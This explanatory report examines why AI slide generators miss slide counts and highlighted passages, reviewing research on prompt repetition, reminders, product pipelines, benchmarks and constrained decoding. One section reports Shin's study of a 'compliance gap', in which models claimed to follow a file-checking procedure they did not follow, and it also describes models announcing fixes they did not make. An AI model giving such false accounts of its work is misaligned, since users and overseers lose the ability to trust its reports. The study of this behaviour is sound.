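Most language models read from left to right, so they can use earlier tokens but not later ones when processing each token. If a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, the model processes every name before it reaches the question. If the whole prompt appears twice, the second list of names comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when processing those names.

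Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models from early 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told the models not to reason and compared one copy of each prompt with two. The second copy significantly raised accuracy in 47 of the 70 combinations of model and test and significantly lowered it in none, by a fairly lenient standard of significance. On the test with the list of names, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the extra length did not cause the improvement.

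The gains were larger when multiple-choice answers came before the question than when they came after it, as the explanation predicts. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) repeated only the question and found no gain or loss on three sets of reading and factual questions. The benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model a second pass over the material, which repeating "eight slides" at the end of a long prompt may not do.

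When the models reasoned step by step, most of the benefit disappeared. Repeating the request gave better results in 5 of 28 tests, worse results in one and about the same in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often starts by restating the request, so the model already has a second copy. Repetition will therefore probably help little in current products that reason before answering.

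The tests also measured whether answers were correct, not whether they met a constraint. Finding a few highlighted passages in a 20-page report is somewhat like finding the 25th name in a list, but producing the wrong number of slides is a different problem, because the word "eight" is easy to find in the prompt.

### A heading and a reminder

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), Mittal put the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" above a constraint and ended the prompt with a sentence telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. Kutomanov reports that this often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%, but describes it as repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt, which Mittal did not do.

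Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, each with a checkable constraint, and gave them to o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models met 86% to 89% of the constraints. When the prompt also asked for other work, such as answering a trivia question or solving five maths problems, compliance fell to as low as 67%. When a heading and a reminder were added to the prompt, compliance was at least 90% for every model and every kind of extra work.

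The emphasised prompts were also easier. In the plain version, the model had to do both the original IFEval task, such as writing an essay, and the extra work. In the emphasised version, Mittal kept the constraint but dropped the original task. With a trivia question added, replies averaged 558 tokens in the plain version and 248 in the emphasised one. This may be why the emphasised prompts often beat even the prompts with no extra work, and it means the comparison can't show how much the emphasis helped.

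In a second experiment, which is a better test, Mittal gave the models one to five constraints at once, with and without the closing reminder. The reminder raised the share of responses that met every constraint by an average of 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In individual settings the change ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, though with ten prompts per setting, 20 points is only two prompts. A generic reminder is easy to add, but it probably won't get a model to follow every constraint when a request has many. Mittal suggests a separate reminder for each constraint, which the experiment did not test.

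Some constraints may need a reminder more than others. When Mittal added one maths problem, DeepSeek's compliance with instructions to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points, while its compliance with word bans did not change. There were only six constraints of each type, but the pattern across types was similar for the other models. A request for a closing slide with contact details is therefore more likely to need a reminder than "no photographs".

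### Where to put the instruction

Anthropic advises putting instructions near the end of long prompts, according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026). Studies of lists of constraints suggest that the best position depends on the model. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that most models followed constraints near the start of a list better, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed later ones better. According to Kutomanov's summary, Eliav tested up to 160 rules and found that moving them between the system prompt and the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

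McMillan ran a much larger test on coding agents, which read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. One line in the file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the line's position, the number of instruction files, and whether another file contradicted the line. The study covered 1,650 sessions with Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.6, and 16,050 functions.

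None of the four changes had a detectable effect. For length and contradiction, the data were 10 to 20 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. For position and the number of files, the study found no difference. That is weaker evidence of no effect, but McMillan estimates that the study had a 99% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of position and an 82% chance of detecting one from the number of files. Position might matter more for complicated instructions than for a fixed comment.

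As the agent wrote more code, the odds of compliance fell by an average of about 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, an agent that marked its first function 90% of the time would mark its fifteenth about 80% of the time. The actual decline was less regular. Much of it occurred in the first three or four functions, and the pattern varied by task. Restating a rule partway through a long job may therefore help more than moving it within the file, though McMillan did not test this.

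### An apology and no change

After the user complains, the model may apologise, announce a corrected eight-slide deck, and then produce twelve slides again. An apology and a promise are a very likely continuation of a complaint, and the model may announce the correction before it has made the new slides. Unless the model or the software counts the slides, nothing ensures that the new deck has eight.

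Training can encourage this. When people rank replies, they can easily see that one sounds cooperative, but they may not see whether the model did what it described. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, measures the result as

compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model says it followed the procedure − share in which it did

with the second share taken from a log of the tools the model used.

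In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files and could either read them one at a time or process them in a batch. Shin wanted them read individually and tried four wordings, with ten sessions per model for each. The table shows the percentage of files that the models read individually:

| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
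|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

With the first wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but followed it in none. Across the six models, at least 90% of replies claimed compliance.

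Shin describes the first wording as just "check these files". If the models received nothing more specific, the zeros are less serious, because processing the files in a batch broke no instruction, but the claims of compliance would still be false. An explicit prohibition raised compliance to 90% or more in four of the six models, though GPT-4o ignored it every time.

The deadline raised individual reading to 75% on average, compared with 66% for the prohibition. This is hard to explain, because a deadline should have made the shortcut more attractive. Mentioning a senior auditor worked perfectly on two models and barely at all on Llama. With so few sessions and such erratic results, this is poor evidence that inventing a deadline helps.

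In Shin's further experiments, a single correction during the session fixed all 30 sessions that had started with the default wording. Taking away the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 75%. Shin also varied where the instruction appeared, including a version that repeated it. These changes explained 9% of the variation in compliance, compared with 36% for the wording. So a plain correction can work very well when the model can do what the user wants but has taken an easier route.

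Shin also argues that the gap is inevitable and that nobody can detect it from text alone. For the first claim, Shin assumes that training rewards only the text of a reply, but developers can also reward what a model does. For the second, Shin assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about the model's behaviour is independent of the text, which is most of what the proof is meant to show. In a test with nine people who saw only the text, the majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have got about five right, so the readers probably were too suspicious as well as lacking information.

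A user can confirm that a deck has eight slides by counting them. The model's claim that "I checked every figure against the report" is much harder to verify, because a model that skipped the check could produce an identical deck.

### Does swearing make it worse?

News reports in November 2026 suggested that rude users get worse help. Their figures come from a company called Searchable, which analysed messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал, 2026), a Ukrainian news story, gives the sample size as 8 million messages. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, states that the chatbot resolved the problem in 24% of cases when the user insulted it and in 35% when the user did not.

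The figures show only a correlation between rudeness and worse answers. 葉 reports that 52% of the hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong answer or a misunderstanding, so many of these conversations were already going badly. 24 Канал presents the figures as proof that rudeness directly harms the answers, while Caddy (2026), in *Stop swearing at ChatGPT*, says more cautiously that it "could be making its answers worse".

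Suppose tone makes no difference, and chatbots resolve 50% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. If half of the polite users have easy problems, their resolution rate is 35%. If only 13% of the insulting users have easy problems, their rate is 24%. These rates match Searchable's figures, even though the insults had no effect in this example.

Researchers could test whether insults matter by copying a failed conversation and sending the same complaint with and without the insult. There is little reason to swear at a model until someone shows that it helps, since an insult contains no information about which slides to cut. Anthropic's usage policy has also banned sustained and needless abuse of Claude since 12 November.

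### Restating everything or starting again

"I said EIGHT" restates one requirement and leaves the others scattered through the conversation. The evidence is stronger for restating all of them. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark in which a user asks about images for up to 20 turns and introduces up to six rules about the form of the answers. The share of rules that three models followed fell from 81% in the first turn to 64% in the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share by 22 points on average. A final restatement also helped in tests by Laban and colleagues and in the IntentFlux benchmark.

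Starting afresh can help more, as it did for GPT-4o in the tests by Laban and colleagues. An experiment by Wang and Sun, also described by Kutomanov, suggests one reason. Models read a stream of changing values and had to report the latest value of each item. Accuracy fell steadily as outdated values accumulated, and the length of the input did not explain the decline. A user who has changed the slide count twice has given the model far fewer outdated values than the experiment did, so starting afresh probably helps her more by removing the old decks than by removing the old slide counts.

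Starting a new conversation also produces another random sample. If the next deck has eight slides, the user can't tell whether starting over helped or "regenerate" would have worked just as well. A new conversation won't clarify an ambiguous prompt or restore highlighting that the software removed.

### Which tactic for which failure

| What went wrong | Tactic with the best support | Main drawback or doubt |
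|---|---|---|
| The model overlooked something in long material | Include the whole prompt twice | Little benefit if the model reasons first |
| It forgot something due at the end of the reply | Add a reminder at the end of the prompt | Small and inconsistent gains with several constraints |
| It took a shortcut | Say plainly what it should have done | The evidence is one study of older models |
| It lost track of requirements from many messages | List every current requirement in one message | The old attempts stay in the context |
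| It keeps reusing parts of an old draft | Start a new conversation with a complete prompt | The user loses the parts she liked |

None of these studies tested slide counts. If the deck has twelve slides because the model gave each section its own slide, writing the instruction in capitals won't help it fit ten sections into six slides, but telling it which sections to merge might.

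## Why can a slide generator ignore the slide count or the highlighted passages?

A slide generator is usually a chain of programs and model calls. Each step works mostly from what the previous step passed on, so a requirement can get lost between any two steps.

Companies publish little about how their products work, but research systems show what such a chain can look like. *DeepPresenter* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents that run on the same model. One gathers material and writes a manuscript, and the other turns the manuscript into slides. In *SeaSlides* (Fang, Wu and Zhang, 2026), one agent plans the deck and another writes slides from the plan, then ordinary software applies a template and exports a PowerPoint file. Commercial products probably go through similar steps.

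### Reading the file

When the user types "feature the highlighted passages", she is referring to marks in her report, so the request works only if the colour reaches the model. "Highlight the cost savings" would mean that the deck should stress those savings. That request is entirely in words, so losing the colour when the file is read doesn't affect it.

Word stores highlighting as a property of the text, while a PDF usually stores it as a separate annotation on top of the page. A program that extracts only the words loses the highlighting from both. DeepPresenter includes a tool that converts files to Markdown, a plain-text format with marks for headings and bold type but no standard mark for highlighting. The highlighting is therefore probably lost in that conversion, though Zheng and colleagues do not report testing this. A product that also shows the model images of the pages might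 keep it.

In *Create a new presentation with Copilot in PowerPoint*, Microsoft advises people to organise a Word document with Styles, such as Word's built-in heading styles, because these help its assistant, Copilot, decide how to break the document into slides. Highlighting is not a Style, so putting each highlighted passage under its own heading might work better than colouring it, though this is an inference from Microsoft's advice.

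On the same help page, Microsoft gives a more serious warning that people who build a deck from a file can't add further instructions to that prompt. If that is still true, a user who attaches her report can't also ask for "eight slides", "feature the highlighted passages" or "no photographs" in that prompt. But the page mixes instructions for several versions of Copilot. *Steer length, tone, style, and images when creating a PowerPoint presentation* (Tran, Kwok and Tuli, 2025) describes a screen where the user types a description and attaches a file together, so the warning may be out of date.

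Long files can also cause highlighted passages to be missed. Microsoft limits the number of words Copilot can process per prompt, according to its *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in PowerPoint*. Adobe's September 2026 help page for Acrobat's presentation tool gives a limit of ten documents and 150 pages in total. A 20-page report is well within Adobe's limit, but if a product cut off the end of a much longer file, it would lose any highlighted passages there, even if it could read the colour.

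### Planning the deck

Some systems store the slide count separately from the rest of the request. *Beyond Code and Pixels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one part of a structured request, alongside the topic, audience and language. Storing the count this way may not guarantee that the generator produces that many slides.

*SlideTailor* (2025), a system that makes slides from scientific papers, takes the slide count from a field and inserts it into a prompt for a model, with the instruction that the slides "must exactly match" it and that sections can be grouped or split to get there. The model can therefore miss the number just as it can miss one the user types into a prompt. A user who sees a box for the slide count can't tell whether the software enforces the number or only passes it to the model.

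The product's own rules can also push a deck past the requested slide count. The built-in instructions in *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) specify a number of slides but also limit each block of text to six bullets. The model must turn longer blocks into tables or split them over several slides. If it keeps splitting blocks when fitting a ten-section report into eight slides, it will exceed the limit. Nobody has reported how often this happens.

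A request for eight slides is ambiguous if the product always adds a title slide, a table of contents and a closing slide. If these count towards the eight, five slides remain for ten sections. If they don't, the user gets eleven slides, and the product has arguably done what she asked.

In *Slide count adjustment & generation; Reference card*, Raven, a user of the slide product PageOn, reports leaving the slide count unchanged and expecting ten slides but getting nine, including the cover and references. In May 2025 a PageOn employee called this a known bug and said the number of slides did not always match the requested or default number. Users could also change the count in the chat, with buttons or in the outline, and the employee acknowledged that having several controls could affect how the AI behaved.

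Many products show users an outline before making the slides, which gives them a chance to catch a wrong count. But one outline entry can cover several slides. In the early version of Microsoft's tool reviewed in Office Watch's *PowerPoint Agent*, each section of the outline could contain several slides, and the reviewer could move or remove sections but not individual slides. Someone who approved eight entries could have ended up with twelve slides.

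### Writing, drawing and exporting

A model may write the slides from the plan rather than from the report. The plan can include the content of a highlighted passage without recording that the user wanted it featured, so the passage can end up as the fourth bullet on slide 6. This is an inference from how the research systems divide the work, and no study seems to have traced highlighted text through a product.

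The order of writing and layout also matters. Zhou and colleagues built one version of their system that chooses a layout and then writes text to fit it, and another that keeps the text fixed and arranges the slide around it. A user who wants a passage quoted in full is safer with the second, because the first may shorten or reword the passage.

Some systems draw a whole slide as a picture. As Zhou and colleagues point out, this turns text and shapes into pixels that are hard to edit. The user can no longer fix a slide by deleting a sentence or moving a box, though the number of slides stays the same.

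Image settings may not cover her third constraint either. Tran and colleagues list four image sources for Copilot: AI-generated images, stock images, brand images, and stock and brand images together. The list has no option for charts only or for no images. She could choose AI-generated images in a cartoonish style, which would avoid photographs but might not suit a cost report.

Export is the step least likely to change the slide count, since it normally turns each finished slide into one page. If the exported file has twelve slides, the deck almost certainly had twelve before export. A slide that failed to render could leave the file one slide short, but none of the product makers discussed here documents such a fault.

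### What the length settings do

The main products differ a good deal in how precisely a user can set the length and in what she can change later. NotebookLM is Google's tool for working with uploaded sources, and Google's *Generate a Slide Deck in NotebookLM* explains its slide feature. Gamma is a web-based deck maker that calls its slides "cards". In *more than 60 cards please!*, a Gamma employee tells Diamond that each paid plan's card limit applies only to the first batch.

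| Product | Setting the length | Changing it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in PowerPoint | Short (3–8 slides), medium (9–17), long (18 or more) or "suggested" | Chat can edit the outline and the finished deck, and can create new slides |
| NotebookLM | Short, default or long, plus a written prompt | Revisions cannot add or remove slides |
| Adobe Acrobat | In the written prompt | The user can edit the finished deck |
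| Gamma | A number of cards, up to the plan's limit | The user can add cards by hand or with AI |

A Copilot user who wants eight slides can choose "short", but that setting also allows five, so she still has to ask for eight in the prompt or correct the outline. Google doesn't specify in its instructions how many slides "short" means.

The settings also depend on the version of PowerPoint. Microsoft moved deck creation into a chat mode called Agent Mode in spring 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Create a presentation and add a slide with Copilot in PowerPoint*. On its help page, Microsoft describes the length settings as still rolling out and file references in Agent Mode as "coming soon", although the notice had promised the file references by the end of June. A user who follows the official steps may therefore find different settings in her copy of PowerPoint.

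NotebookLM's limits on revision matter most for this user. She can't use the revision tool to remove four slides from a twelve-slide deck. Google also warns that the tool doesn't use the sources when it revises a deck, so if a highlighted passage is missing, she would have to paste it into the revision request instead of asking for "the passage I marked on page 9." Each revision also produces an entirely new deck.

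In a Gamma feedback thread titled *AI generator doesn't make the number of slides I requested*, one user asked for 30 cards and got 13, another kept getting 24 or 25, and a third supplied a 17-slide outline and got six. A Gamma employee confirmed that the generator can fail in "freeform" mode when people ask for longer text, and recommended a mode that works card by card. These complaints don't show how common the problem is.

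One setting can cancel another. According to a third-party guide on SkillsMP, which is a weak source, Gamma ignores the requested number of cards if other software sets Gamma to start a new card at each marked break. A user with ten marked sections would then get ten cards, whatever number she had chosen.

### How often do products miss the count?

*PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) is the most detailed test of slide products, but it doesn't explain why they can ignore the slide count or highlighted passages. It tested eight systems on 238 tasks with source material averaging 34 pages. Each task set a range for the number of slides, such as 21 to 35, and listed the sections the deck had to contain. A language model then checked each deck against about 54 yes-or-no questions per task and compared every slide with the sources. Partly meeting a requirement counted as failing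 it.

NotebookLM had the best overall score, 62.5 out of 100, followed by Manus 1.6 at 57.8. On including the required content, a Chinese product called Tiangong scored 68.8 and NotebookLM scored 67.8. Even the best products failed about three in ten of these checks, although the instructions specified what to include and averaged 2,300 tokens, compared with about 26 for the request in the opening example.

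Chen and colleagues cut overlong decks to the maximum number of slides before scoring them. They did this because a good deck has to compress its material. That is reasonable, but the cuts hide how many decks were too long. If their program counted the slides after the cut, an overlong deck would have passed the length check. Cutting off the end of a deck could also remove a required conclusion and lower its content score.

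The slide count has little effect on the overall score. In the published example, it is one check in a category that averages 13 checks, and the overall score is the average of five categories. Missing the count would therefore lower the score by about 1.5 points out of 100 (1/13 × 1/5), so a product could get the length wrong every time and still rank first.

Zheng and colleagues come closer to measuring whether generators follow the requested slide count. A program checked whether the finished decks from 128 tasks had the requested number of slides, language and aspect ratio. Sixty-two of the tasks specified a slide count. The score was the share of requirements met, scaled to a maximum of 5. Gamma scored 4.93, while PPTAgent, an older research system, scored between 3.72 and 4.22, depending on the model it used.

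The paper gives no separate figure for slide counts, but Gamma's score implies that it missed at most five of the 62 counts, or about 8%. Gamma lost 0.07 points out of 5, or 1.4%, which over 128 tasks is equivalent to failing about 1.8 tasks completely. No task had more than three requirements, so each missed count took away at least a third of a task's score.

This fits the complaints on Gamma's own site, because the test asked for at most 20 slides, while most of the users who gave a number had wanted 30. It also suggests that a request for eight slides should usually work in Gamma, though the result may depend on whether the user enters the number in the setting or the prompt. We can't conclude much about PPTAgent from the same calculation, because even its best score was low enough that it could have missed nearly every count.

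Zheng and colleagues used 1,024 practice runs to train a smaller model, and 802 of them passed the quality filters. Of the runs that failed, 13.5% broke a stated requirement, which is about 30 runs, or 3% of the total. But a separate AI reviewer had pointed out mistakes during those runs, and many others failed for technical reasons before anyone could judge their length.

### Points the user wants stressed

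When a user asks for emphasis in words, the model receives the request, but the deck may still not reflect it. *PresentBench* shows that products leave out content that the instructions explicitly require. *X+Slides* (2026) is less directly relevant because it tests whether a product covers what a particular audience needs to know.

When the prompt named the audience, NotebookLM's coverage rose from 66% to 73% for specialists but fell from 82% to 74% for learners and from 85% to 79% for decision makers. With only 20 cases per group, all these differences could be chance, so naming the audience had no clear effect. Telling the tool "this is for the finance committee" is probably a poor substitute for asking it to "give the cost savings their own slide".

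### Can she edit the deck instead?

Regenerating a whole deck seems wasteful when eleven slides are good and one is bad. Researchers have begun to test how well AI systems edit existing decks. *PPTArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of editing instructions for real PowerPoint files and an editing system called PPTPilot. Even a short request, such as resizing the subtitles and aligning two logos, can require coordinated changes on several slides.

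*EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) introduced a harder successor in August, with 183 tasks on 28 decks made by people. Its labels show which objects an edit should change, could change or must leave alone. An edit succeeded only if every target slide was right and nothing else in the deck had changed without permission.

Their own system, which identifies the objects to edit and then changes them with a fixed set of tools, succeeded on 74.9% of tasks with GPT-6 Sol. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, managed 73.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. PPTPilot reached at most 51.4%. A current system can carry out most of these edits, but about a quarter of the results still contain an error or an unrequested change.

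Claude Code succeeded on 74% of tasks in decks of up to ten slides and 84% in decks of 11 to 30, but only 56% in longer ones. Longer decks give an editor more chances to miss a slide, and one miss fails the whole task. The user's deck is short enough that this is less of a risk.

Restricting what each editor could change also helped. When Kim and colleagues replaced their group of specialised editors with a single editor that could use every tool, the single editor changed 98 slides it should have left alone, compared with 9 for the group. Overall success fell by 12 percentage points.

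These results are encouraging for someone who wants to replace a photograph or restore a missing sentence, but they are less informative about cutting twelve slides to eight. Fixed rules could check the outcome of 157 of the 183 tasks, such as changing the body font throughout a deck. Merging slides well requires deciding what the audience can do without, and the user may have to decide that herself.

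### Was the request dropped or disobeyed?

A user can often find out where her request failed with a few quick tests. The tests are based on how these systems work, but nobody seems to have evaluated them as a method.

1. **Check what the product received.** Look at the length setting and any limit in the plan. In NotebookLM, "View custom prompt" shows the prompt behind a deck. If "eight" isn't there, the model had little chance of obeying it.
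2. **Decide what counts as a slide.** Set aside the cover, the contents page and the closing slide. If eight remain, ask for "eight slides in total, including the cover".
3. **Test the highlighting with a dull sentence.** In a copy of the report, highlight something no summary would include, such as a postal address. Then ask the product to list the highlighted passages word for word. If it lists the address, the highlighting arrived. If it lists only important-sounding passages, it is probably guessing.
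4. **Paste the passages into the prompt.** If they now appear prominently, the product probably lost the highlighting when it read the file. If they are still missing, the fault lies in a later step or in the model.
5. **Change the number.** Ask for five slides and then for fifteen. If the length hardly moves, the number isn't reaching the model or something is overriding it. If the length moves but misses, the model received the number and didn't follow it exactly.
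6. **Compare the outline with the deck.** Ask for a numbered outline with one entry per slide. Twelve entries mean that the planning went wrong, and she can say which ones to merge. If the outline has eight entries and the deck has twelve slides, a later step split them.

The highlighting test has to be run in the tool that makes the deck, if that tool can answer questions. A chat window in the same product may read files differently, so a correct list of highlighted passages from the chat doesn't prove that the slide generator read the highlighting. Random variation can also make a single result misleading, so tests are worth repeating, although some products limit how many decks a user can make.

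## Which requirements can software enforce instead of asking the model?

When a model receives a request for eight slides and still produces twelve, the product's developers can enforce the length in software. They can make any other length impossible, or have the software reject a deck of the wrong length before the user sees it. This works because a program can count slides, but it wouldn't work for a requirement such as persuasiveness, which no program can reliably check.

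### Blocking the wrong token

Constrained decoding enforces a rule while the model is writing. The developer first writes a schema, which is a formal description of the output. Most schemas describe JSON, a text format in which square brackets enclose a list and commas separate its items. The part of a schema that describes an eight-slide deck might look like this:

```
"slides": {
  "type": "array",
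  "minItems": 8,
  "maxItems": 8,
  "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/slide" }
}
```

The last line refers to a separate description of a single slide, with fields for its title and text. The software then does the following:

1. It compiles the schema into a set of states, each with its own list of allowed tokens.
2. It runs the model, which computes a probability for every token as usual.
3. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
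4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It draws a token, moves to the next state and returns to step 2.

If the model gave an allowed token the probability p_i, its new probability is

p_i / Z, where Z is the sum of p_j over all allowed tokens j

In the deck example, the states keep count of the finished slides. Suppose the model is inclined to stop after seven slides, or to carry on after eight:

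| Slides finished | Model's probabilities | Allowed next | Probabilities after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | End the list 60%, start another slide 40% | Start another slide | Start another slide 100% |
| 8 | End the list 10%, start another slide 90% | End the list | End the list 100% |

The list can't close after seven slides because the closing bracket has a probability of zero there, however likely the model thought it was.

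This enforces the slide count but doesn't make the model plan for it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model gives each of the report's ten sections its own slide, and a 10% chance that it merges sections to fit them all into eight slides. Both plans are still within the limit at slide 3, so the software blocks neither. In the 90% case, the title and agenda take two slides, the first six sections take the other six, and the software then ends the list, leaving out the last four sections.

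It would be better to pick only from decks the model would have finished in eight slides by itself, since nearly all of those merge sections. But Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, note that doing this exactly is computationally infeasible, and existing methods only approximate it. In practice, developers also describe the schema in the prompt, which gives the model a chance to plan for eight slides.

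### Which providers enforce the length of a list?

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists both "minItems" and "maxItems" as supported, except for models that a customer has trained further. Google's *Structured outputs* lists both for Gemini. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* allows only a minimum of 0 or 1 and no maximum, so a developer can guarantee that the list isn't empty but not that it has eight items. Databricks, which hosts other companies' models, states in its *Structured outputs* that its service doesn't enforce list lengths.

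A developer can still get exactly eight slides from Claude by replacing the list with eight required fields, named "slide_1" to "slide_8". Anthropic enforces required fields and doesn't allow extra ones.

Providers also treat unsupported rules differently. OpenAI and Anthropic return an error. Google Cloud's *Structured output* says that the service ignores unsupported fields and processes the request anyway. Most of Anthropic's helper code removes an unsupported rule and adds it to the field's description as an instruction, which the model may not follow. Some of these helpers then check the reply against the original rule, but at least one does not.

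Other software can also remove the rule before it reaches the model. In *AI SDK Google silently strips minItems maxItems*, a developer reports that a library for connecting products to Gemini removed the minimum and maximum item limits from requests without warning. A developer can therefore require exactly eight slides in a schema, use a provider that supports the limit, and still get twelve.

These rules change. OpenAI once rejected both list limits, as vmalyi reported in *"min-" & "maxItems" are not supported in Structured Output*, a thread on the company's forum. The current documentation describes what each company intends, but nobody seems to have published a test of how reliably each company's software enforces a count.

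### Eight slides with nothing on them

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a deck, but the eight slides may still be empty, repetitive or wrong. A developer can require a minimum length for each slide's text, but filler would satisfy that. According to dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, last checked in February 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini and dottxt's own service supports a rule that the items in a list must differ, so eight identical slides would pass.

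Forcing the model to follow a schema can cause errors. OpenAI warns that the model may make things up if the input has nothing to do with the schema. If the schema requires eight slides, the model also has to fill all eight, even when the source report only has enough material for five.

The format guarantee also has exceptions. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons, or reach its output limit partway through the sixth of eight slides. The user will also get nine slides instead of eight if the product adds a cover after the model finishes.

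### Does enforcing a format make the answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of a set of school maths problems in plain text, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. A strict format helped on some classification tasks.

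Part of the problem was the order of the fields. In a puzzle that required joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help.

The company dottxt, which makes the constrained decoding library Outlines, disputed the findings. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the prompts for structured and free answers differed, and that one of the structured prompts mentioned neither JSON nor the fields. He wrote better prompts and reran three tests on Llama 3 8B. Structured answers beat free ones by 78% to 77% on maths, 77% to 73% on the last-letter puzzle, and 44% to 41% on tracking shuffled objects. dottxt has a commercial interest in this result, and Kurt tested only one model, but his criticism of the prompts seems fair.

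Newer experiments have largely explained the disagreement. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy on maths, science and logic questions by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it accounted for only 1.6. The table shows the average change from free text, in percentage points, for some of their ten models:

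| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Requesting a format in the prompt did not lower the newer commercial models' scores. GPT-5.4 nano did very badly when software enforced formats other than JSON. When software enforced JSON, its scores on the three tests changed by between −2.0 and +4.4.

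Lee and colleagues also tested writing, which is closer to making slides. Asking for a document in LaTeX, a markup language, lowered GPT-5 nano's quality score by 4.8 points. When the model wrote the text freely and then converted it to LaTeX, the score fell by 1.5 points.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Constrained Decoding* in October. In their tests of eleven open models, enforcing a format did at least as well as giving the same prompt without enforcement. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that contained information about the answer, such as a requirement that it have exactly four letters.

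The two studies mark answers differently, which may account for some of the gap between them. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, so enforcement gets credit for preventing formatting errors. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from a badly formatted reply. The stricter marking is more relevant to a slide product that can't draw anything without a readable list.

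Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that enforcement can't hurt. If the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the correct answer obeys the rule, then

new probability of the correct answer = old probability / Z*

Z* is the product of the sums Z at each step leading to that answer. It is never more than 1, so the probability can't fall.

The proof is right but less reassuring than it might seem. In the deck example, enforcing the slide count in software leaves the chance of a well-merged deck at 10%. The other 90% used to be complete decks with too many slides, and are now eight-slide decks that stop at section six. A user who cares more about the content than the count may prefer the twelve slides.

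Enforcing an output format can hurt small models the most. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters may produce a wrong answer in a valid schema because formatting uses up so much of its limited capacity. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), letting a model with 1 billion parameters write a free-form draft first raised the share of its maths answers that were both correct and valid from 15% to 39%.

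The risk of worse reasoning is therefore a weak argument against using JSON for a deck with a current commercial model. However, these experiments mostly used short answers and simple schemas, and none required a model to fit a long report into a fixed number of slides. A developer can reduce that risk by putting a field for the plan before the list of slides. OpenAI's models fill in fields in schema order, so the model would have to assign the ten sections to slides before writing any slides.

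### Leaving the decision to ordinary code

A developer can also have a program make the decision instead of the model. If the program calls the model once for each of eight slides, the deck will have eight slides even if the model can't count. The same program can set the font, the page size and the date.

This approach also suits the user's other constraints. If the software can read the highlighting, it can copy the passages into the deck word for word, so the model can't shorten or reword them. For "no photographs", the schema can allow only "chart", "diagram" and "none" as image types, and the program can block anything else from being inserted.

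The disadvantage is rigidity. A program that always makes eight slides will make eight even when the material needs only six. And if each model call writes one slide without seeing a shared plan, three of the slides may make the same point.

### Checking and trying again

A validator is a program that checks a finished output against a rule. If a deck has twelve slides, the validator can send it back to the model with a message such as "12 slides found, 8 required", and the user never sees the failed attempt.

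If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of attempts needed is 1/p. A product that gets the count right 92% of the time would need about 1.09 attempts per deck, and one that gets it right 20% of the time would need five. But Vasileva found that repeated attempts tend to fail on the same requests, so hard requests will need more attempts than this and some may never succeed. A specific error message should help, because it gives the model information that a plain retry doesn't.

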